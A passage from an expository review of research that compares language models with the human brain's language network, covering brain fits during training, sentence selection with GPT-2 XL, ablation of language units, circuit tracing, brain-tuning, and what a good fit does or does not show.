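AlKhamissi and colleagues also tracked two kinds of ability. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form agrees with a subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires knowledge and reasoning. Neuroscience supports the distinction, since people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic and reason. The team measured formal competence with BLiMP and another set of grammar tests, and functional competence with six tests of scientific knowledge, common sense, and social and physical reasoning.

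Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, around when the models' fit to brain activity did. Functional competence developed later and kept improving. Across training, the fit followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence (p < 0.002). AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly represents the structure of language, and that other brain systems handle much of the knowledge and reasoning.

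The timing is stronger evidence against late-developing abilities as the main source of the fit than it is for grammar. Anything else a model learns between 128 million and 8 billion tokens would also rise along with the fit. Word meaning is an obvious candidate, since static word vectors accounted for much of GPT-2 XL's fit in the passage experiments. The functional tests may also miss early progress, because they count only whether an answer is right. The three smallest models often did no better than chance on these tests, and the team had to leave them out of this comparison.

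During the first 2 billion or so tokens of training, better next-word prediction went with a better fit to brain recordings. After that the correlation weakened, even though the recordings left room for a better fit. The correlation between brain fit and fit to reading times also weakened, and in the larger models it became negative. AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret this as the stage when models become better than people at prediction. Their evidence about people's predictions comes from guessing experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, which gave only a rough estimate of human perplexity.

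*Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network* (Duan, Wang and Cai, 2026) found a different sequence. It analysed a Pythia model with 410 million weights, a size that AlKhamissi and colleagues had also tested.

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Points in training | 34 | 31 |
| Brain recordings | Five sets | Three sets, all fMRI |
| Part of the model used | 128 language-selective units | Best-fitting layer |
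| Brain fit levels off | By about 8 billion tokens | Near 100 billion tokens |

In the study by Duan and colleagues, prediction of Wikipedia text levelled off near 8 billion tokens, while the average brain fit kept improving. In the earlier study, brain fit stopped improving first. The choice of brain areas may explain part of the disagreement. Duan and colleagues found that the fit in a few left temporal and parietal areas closely followed prediction, whereas most frontal areas and several in the right hemisphere matched the model later or less steadily. Scores on tests of meaning and comprehension also helped explain variation in the fit that prediction did not. This conflicts with the idea that only formal competence matters, at least outside the core language areas.

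We can't be sure of either sequence until someone explains the difference in timing. But both studies found long periods in which prediction and brain fit did not improve together, so how well a model fits the brain must depend on more than its skill at predicting the next word.

Early in training the two do rise together, but this doesn't require a shared objective either. To predict the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", a model benefits from representing that "keys" is the subject and is plural. A listener needs the same information to understand what is rusty. Training on prediction may therefore produce features that are useful for comprehension in general, and those features could match the brain whatever the brain is trying to do. Antonello and Huth put this alternative in the title of a 2024 paper, *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?*

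Results from BERT-style models, which have a different objective, support this alternative. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged the activity across each sentence, these models fitted the passage recordings about as well as GPT-style models. The best evidence against it comes from the artificial-language experiment by Yang, Yu and colleagues, in which the prediction model matched learners' brains more closely, although that model's training text differed as well as its objective.

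The claim that people anticipate language is well supported, especially by the effects of entropy and the timing of conversation. It is much less certain how specific their expectations are, since no recording of natural listening has yet clearly shown the brain preparing a particular word. There is little independent evidence that the brain shares the models' objective. The experiments on constituents and the studies of training both count against the simplest form of that claim, in which the brain tries equally hard to predict every word and models that predict better always match the brain better. The brain could still learn partly from its errors about upcoming words while also pursuing other goals.

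## Interventions, and what can be inferred from a match

A model can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with how people understand language, as the problems with sentence position and word length show. Researchers can test such explanations by changing the sentences people read, the model's internal parts, or its training data.

### Choosing sentences that raise or lower brain activity

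In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 XL to find sentences that would produce unusually strong or weak responses in the language network. Five people first read 1,000 varied sentences in an fMRI scanner. The team fitted a ridge regression that predicted the network's average response to each sentence from GPT-2 XL's activity at the last token. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

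The team then used the regression to rank about 1.8 million other sentences. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted response, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read these sentences, mixed at random with the original 1,000. Four others read 240 sentences of each kind, grouped into blocks by kind. The table sets the response to ordinary sentences at 100.

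| Sentences | Mixed order | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for a strong response | 186 | 113 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 |
| Chosen for a weak response | 2.5 | 43 |

Both designs confirmed the predictions, although the effect sizes varied widely and few people took part. The experiment also avoids some of the worst problems of earlier encoding studies. The regression was fitted to separate six-word sentences, so it could not rely on word count or position in a passage. The team then tested it on new sentences and new people. For the ordinary sentences, its predictions correlated with the new people's responses at 0.30. Tuckute and colleagues estimate that differences between people would limit even a perfect model to 0.39.

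GPT-2 XL's contribution is less clear. Many of the sentences chosen to produce a strong response are odd. Even among the ordinary sentences, the network responded more strongly to those that were less probable, less grammatical or less plausible (correlations of 0.30 to 0.38). A person asked to pick strange sentences might also have raised activity. A comparison with sentences chosen by surprisal alone would show how much the rest of the model's activity adds. A regression based on BERT also predicted the original responses well, so the fit does not depend specifically on next-token prediction.

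In a further test, a program altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. When two people read the altered sentences, those meant to raise activity did so by 57%, but those meant to lower it did not. Many resembled word lists, which the regression had never been fitted on.

Tuckute and colleagues call their result causal control. The choice of sentence does cause the difference in brain activity, but this doesn't show that the brain arrives at its response by the same steps as the model. A person can use lemon juice to make someone salivate without knowing how the salivary glands work.

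### Removing a model's language units

Experimenters can intervene far more freely in a model than in a person. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for the equivalent of a language network inside models, using the test that locates it in people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords and recorded every unit, meaning each of the numbers that a layer passes on. For each unit they calculated

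t = (mean for sentences − mean for nonwords) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of its activity for the two kinds of text. The units with the highest t counted as language units.

The team then set these units to zero, a procedure called ablation, and tested the models again. In ten models with up to 13 billion weights, ablating language units that made up 0.125% of all units (164 of 131,072 in one Llama model) lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% of its units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when those were language units, and with "jumps over the lazy dog" when they were chosen at random.

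The language units also behaved somewhat like the human language network. They responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, equations or computer code, and small sets of them predicted brain recordings better than random sets of the same size.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers a less interesting explanation. Some units are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model's output. A test that looks for differences in activity might pick out these units whatever their function. Setting any unit to zero can also give later layers input unlike any they received in training.

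Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 leaves t unchanged, so high activity alone can't make a unit count as a language unit. This weakens the first part of the objection, but the selected units could still include very active ones, and a random set would contain few of those. A better control would ablate equally active units that don't respond more strongly to sentences, and set each unit to its average activity instead of zero.

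Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 67 grammatical phenomena, locating the units that responded most to each one in seven open models. According to an earlier version of the study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the top 1% of units for a phenomenon reduced performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Different kinds of agreement relied on the same units, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a separate rule for each.

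The method has worked less well for abilities other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for mathematical reasoning in three of ten models, and for understanding other people's beliefs in four. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) then tested 11 language models and 5 that also accept images, and added a control, ablating the least active units. Ablating the supposedly specialised units did not do significantly more damage than the controls. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did the most damage. Ablating the units selected for mathematics also lowered performance on tests about beliefs more than ablating the units selected for beliefs.

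These results show that a unit's response to a task can be a poor guide to whether the model needs that unit, and that random units are not a sufficient control. They do not refute the finding about language, since Jamaa and colleagues did not test language units.

### Tracing the parts that perform a task

Hanna and colleagues used a more careful method to ask whether models separate grammar from reasoning and knowledge as the brain appears to. A circuit is a small set of connections within a model that is enough to perform a task. To test a proposed circuit for choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", they ran the model on that phrase. Outside the circuit, they replaced the model's activity with its activity on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The circuit's faithfulness is

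F = (circuit's score − altered score) / (full score − altered score)

where the altered score is the whole model's score on the altered phrase. Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If the full model scores 0.6, the altered phrase gives −0.6 and the circuit scores 0.45, then F = 1.05 / 1.2, or 87.5%. The researchers required at least 85%. This method avoids zeros, and it tests whether a set of connections is sufficient as well as whether the model needs it.

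They found circuits for ten tasks in five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks concerned grammar, word forms or word meanings, and the other five required knowledge, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of language tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one language task and one other task. If each circuit had 1,000 connections, two language tasks would share about 260 and a mixed pair about 200. This small difference is hard to reconcile with a single language network like the one neuroscientists describe in people.

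However, circuits for language tasks performed other language tasks better than reasoning or knowledge tasks, so different connections may perform similar functions. The human side of the comparison is also disputed. Hanna and colleagues cite neuroscientists who question both the evidence for the language network and the separation of language from its use.

### Thinking without language

Brain damage in people is roughly equivalent to ablation. Damage to the language areas can cause aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak or understand language. People with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people believe, according to research cited by Xie and Alanwar. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used such evidence in 2024 to argue that people can think without language.

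Most of these people had a working command of language before the damage, so their cases do not show that thought would develop normally without language. Xie and Alanwar also describe deaf adults in Nicaragua who learned only an early form of a new sign language as children. These adults did worse on tests about false beliefs. Language may help people acquire abilities that they can later use without it.

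Losing its language units affects a model more broadly than aphasia affects a person. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the model can no longer process the question, so it fails at every task posed in words. This is partly because the model's only input is text, whereas a person with aphasia can look at a sum or watch what someone does. A fairer comparison would be to ablate the language units of a model that accepts images and then give it problems in pictures.

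People use brain networks outside the language network to solve demanding problems and reason about beliefs. Even a perfect model of the language network would therefore not explain how someone checks a restaurant bill or guesses that a friend is lying. The recordings by Tuckute and colleagues could not help explain these abilities, because the noise ceiling was only 0.07 in the left-sided areas of the network that handles demanding tasks, which left almost no consistent response to predict.

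A language model may do mathematics well, and its activity may also predict the language network's responses well. These are separate facts, and even together they provide no evidence about whether the model does mathematics as people do.

### Training models on brain recordings

Researchers can also try to make a model more like the brain. In brain-tuning, they train an existing model further so that its activity better predicts recordings of brain activity from people listening to stories or watching films. If the improvement extends to people and material outside the training data, the model has learned something general about brain responses.

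*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) included a control in which models were trained on the same speech, but with each passage paired with the fMRI response to a different one. These models matched the brain much less well after the training than before it, so further training on the stories was not enough to improve the match. But training on mismatched responses should do harm, so a comparison with these models overstates the benefit of brain-tuning, and the original model is the fairer comparison.

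*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that tuned speech models needed a fifth as much fMRI data to reliably match a new person's brain responses. They also matched responses to new stories better and improved on tasks that involve meaning. The improvement on those tasks is the most interesting result, because a better brain score could come from any feature that correlates with the recordings. The recordings may have acted like a teacher model in distillation, passing on information about meaning that the speech model lacked.

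The effects of changing the training text are harder to interpret. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) trained models further on the text that participants had read. This improved the models' predictions of both the text and the brain recordings, but one improvement may not have caused the other. Scrambling the words affected both predictions, yet the models still partly matched the recordings. The paper concludes that neither next-word prediction nor information about individual words fully explains the match.

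Brain-tuning can make a model more useful for studying the brain, but the match it produces is weak evidence that the model resembled the brain before tuning. The same problem arises with Centaur, whose developers trained it on the human choices it was meant to explain.

### What follows from a good fit

The usual argument from brain scores has this form:

If the brain worked like the model, the model would fit the recordings.

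The model fits the recordings.

Therefore the brain works like the model.

A model's resemblance to human behaviour or brain activity does not imply that the mind works like the model. A clock that stopped at noon shows the same time at noon as a working clock. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines this inference. The reverse argument is valid. If a brain that works like the model must match it, and the two don't match, then the brain doesn't work like the model. In practice, though, a poor match may just mean that the recordings were too noisy.

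Scientists seldom claim that their evidence is a logical proof, and a good fit can still make a theory more probable. How much more depends on how likely the fit would be if the theory were false:

new odds = old odds × P(fit | same procedure) / P(fit | different procedure)

Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that the brain and a model use the same procedure. If a good fit is 90% likely with the same procedure and 80% likely with a different one, observing it raises the researcher's estimate only to 22%. If the model instead passes a demanding test that it would pass 60% of the time with the same procedure and 10% of the time with a different one, the estimate rises from 20% to 60%. The discovery that simple features can produce high brain scores makes a good fit weaker evidence of a shared procedure, because it raises the probability of a good fit between systems that work differently.

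### Hard problems and few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle is a reason to take a good fit more seriously. The harder a problem is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so two systems that both solve a hard problem are more likely to resemble each other.

A table of 100 answers is enough to add any two single digits, but a table for two 20-digit numbers would need 10⁴⁰ entries. Any practical system has to exploit the structure of the numbers, for instance by adding digits in columns and carrying. If two systems add long numbers correctly, it is reasonable to infer that neither relies on a complete table.

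A model that handles almost any English sentence probably has to represent some of what people represent, such as which noun is the subject. This makes shared representations plausible even when the brain scores are hard to interpret. It is much weaker evidence that the model and people use the same procedure, since two adders can both carry digits even if one works in binary and the other in decimal.

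The principle also assumes that both systems face the same problem under similar limits. Nobody has established that the brain's goal is to predict the next word, and a reader's memory is much more limited than a model's. Even GPT-2 and Pythia, which were trained on the same task, work differently inside. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) links strong alignment to "minimal" solutions to hard tasks, and a model that can memorise a lot of text may not have found a minimal one.

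Cao and Yamins also address what a model must do to explain something. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes models that only describe a phenomenon from models that identify the parts and activities producing it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) reports that Craver and David Kaplan required an explanatory model to correspond to the underlying mechanism. Cao and Yamins revised this requirement to allow for abstraction, so a model need not copy every part of the brain. Their example is a deep image-recognition network used to model the primate visual pathway.

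This standard is sensible because a model as detailed as a brain would be about as hard to understand as a brain. But researchers still have to specify which parts of a language model correspond to which brain processes, and a regression that combines 1,600 units to predict one voxel does not identify those correspondences.

### Models as organisms to experiment on

Toneva suggests treating a pretrained language model more like a mouse or a fruit fly, as a complex system whose workings researchers must first discover. They can then disturb those workings and see whether the model's match with the brain changes. Scientists normally build a computational model to express a theory and then test the theory by testing the model, but nobody designed a pretrained language model's internal methods to express a theory of the brain.

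The removal of word length information by Toneva's team is an example. In this approach, the investigation starts with a brain score. Toneva also hopes to find out what brain-tuned models have learned and use it to form new hypotheses about the auditory cortex. She acknowledges that tuning requires large amounts of brain data and that researchers are still working out how to map models onto brains.

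The comparison with animals is limited because mice and people share ancestors, which gives biologists a reason to expect some of the same mechanisms in both, while language models and people do not. A mechanism found in a model therefore remains a hypothesis about people until an experiment on people supports it. Tosato and colleagues suggest that similar effects from disturbing models and brains would indicate similar algorithms. The evidence would be more convincing if the effects matched in detail, for example if a model and a group of patients both lost one kind of sentence but kept another. A general collapse of language in both would not be enough, since almost any system fails if it loses enough parts.

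### Resemblance inherited from human text

Language models may resemble people because they train on text that people wrote. The essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* proposes that models copy the results of human thought from this text, so that pretraining would work like an indirect and very crude scan of human minds. If so, a simple learning method could give a network abilities like those of the mind even if the brain doesn't use a similar method.

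As evidence, the essay points out that models trained to predict video have not shown the same abilities, although video contains far more direct information about the physical world. This fits the copying account, but video also differs from text in that much of it is detail, such as moving leaves, that is hard to predict and seldom useful. Xie and Alanwar also report that image models trained without any language now represent images as well as models trained with captions, so human descriptions are evidently not essential for learning to represent what is in a photograph.

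Inheritance and similar learning can both be true, because children also learn from what other people say. Reducing the training text to a child's share does not separate them. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, trained models on about that amount, but their text still came from people. Several other experiments could help:

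- Researchers could remove a human habit from the training text and see whether the model develops it anyway, the test suggested earlier for the content effect.
- They could teach people and untrained models the same invented language, with sentences generated by a program. Neither could then take anything from earlier speakers of it. The experiment with the board-game language Brocanto2 came close to this, but the people already spoke Mandarin.
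- They could keep the text the same and change the learning method. If very different methods produced the same resemblance to people, the text would be the more likely source. The success of BERT in predicting the responses recorded by Tuckute and colleagues points this way, though BERT also learns by predicting words.
- They could compare the course of learning. Inherited knowledge might look the same at the end, but similar learners should also make the same mistakes along the way and respond alike when the order of the material changes.

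The experiments may become harder to run cleanly, because people have begun to copy models too. Xie and Alanwar cite a study which found that words ChatGPT tends to use became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release.

### The evidence each claim requires

People who call a model human-like may mean several different things. The table lists the evidence each claim requires and a common finding that falls short of it.

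| Claim | Evidence required | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | The same answers and errors on new items, with equal instructions and practice | Equal average scores |
| Same representation | Prediction of brain responses to new material beyond what simple features explain, or matching similarities on new items | A high brain score without controls |
| Same procedure | Corresponding intermediate steps, and the same pattern of errors when researchers disrupt them | Similar activity or similar final probabilities |
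| Same way of learning | The same changes in response to the same new material, including its order and amount | Similar knowledge at the end |
| Same motives | The same goals across unfamiliar situations, including ones where imitating people and pursuing the goal lead to different actions | Kind or angry words |

A claim lower in the table does not always depend on those above it. For example, two students can learn in the same way from different books and give different answers. Motives are the hardest to test, because a model trained on text about generous people can describe and imitate generosity without having it as a goal. Byrnes's argument about post-training concerns situations in which a model that imitates a goal would act differently from one that has it. No brain score measures how a model will behave in those situations.

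### Small models and the systems of 2026

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. GPT-2 XL, which Tuckute and colleagues used, has 1.5 billion weights, while a model in one of the reward-training studies has a trillion. Researchers need access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give for their best systems. Tracing circuits also takes a lot of memory and computation, and Hanna and colleagues say 8 billion weights was about the limit for their methods.

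They studied base models but expect post-trained ones to give similar results, citing research that found further training mostly strengthens existing circuits. Some evidence supports this, since two of the ten models in which AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated language units had been trained to follow instructions, and both showed the effect. Post-training also starts from pretrained weights, so it would be surprising if it replaced everything a model had learned about grammar.

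The expectation is much less certain for reasoning and goals. The heavily post-trained systems of 2026 were trained far more on rewards than these models were, and many write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Nothing in a brain recording of someone reading a six-word sentence obviously corresponds to that reasoning. Post-training also changes a model's probabilities, so a result about surprisal in GPT-2 may not apply to the newer systems.

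When a developer releases a model both before and after post-training, researchers can partly test whether findings about the base model still hold for the post-trained one. They could ablate the same units in both versions and compare the effects on grammar, mathematics and the choice between honest and dishonest answers. If only the effects on grammar stayed the same, studies of base models would remain a good guide to how current systems process sentences, but a poor guide to how they select actions.
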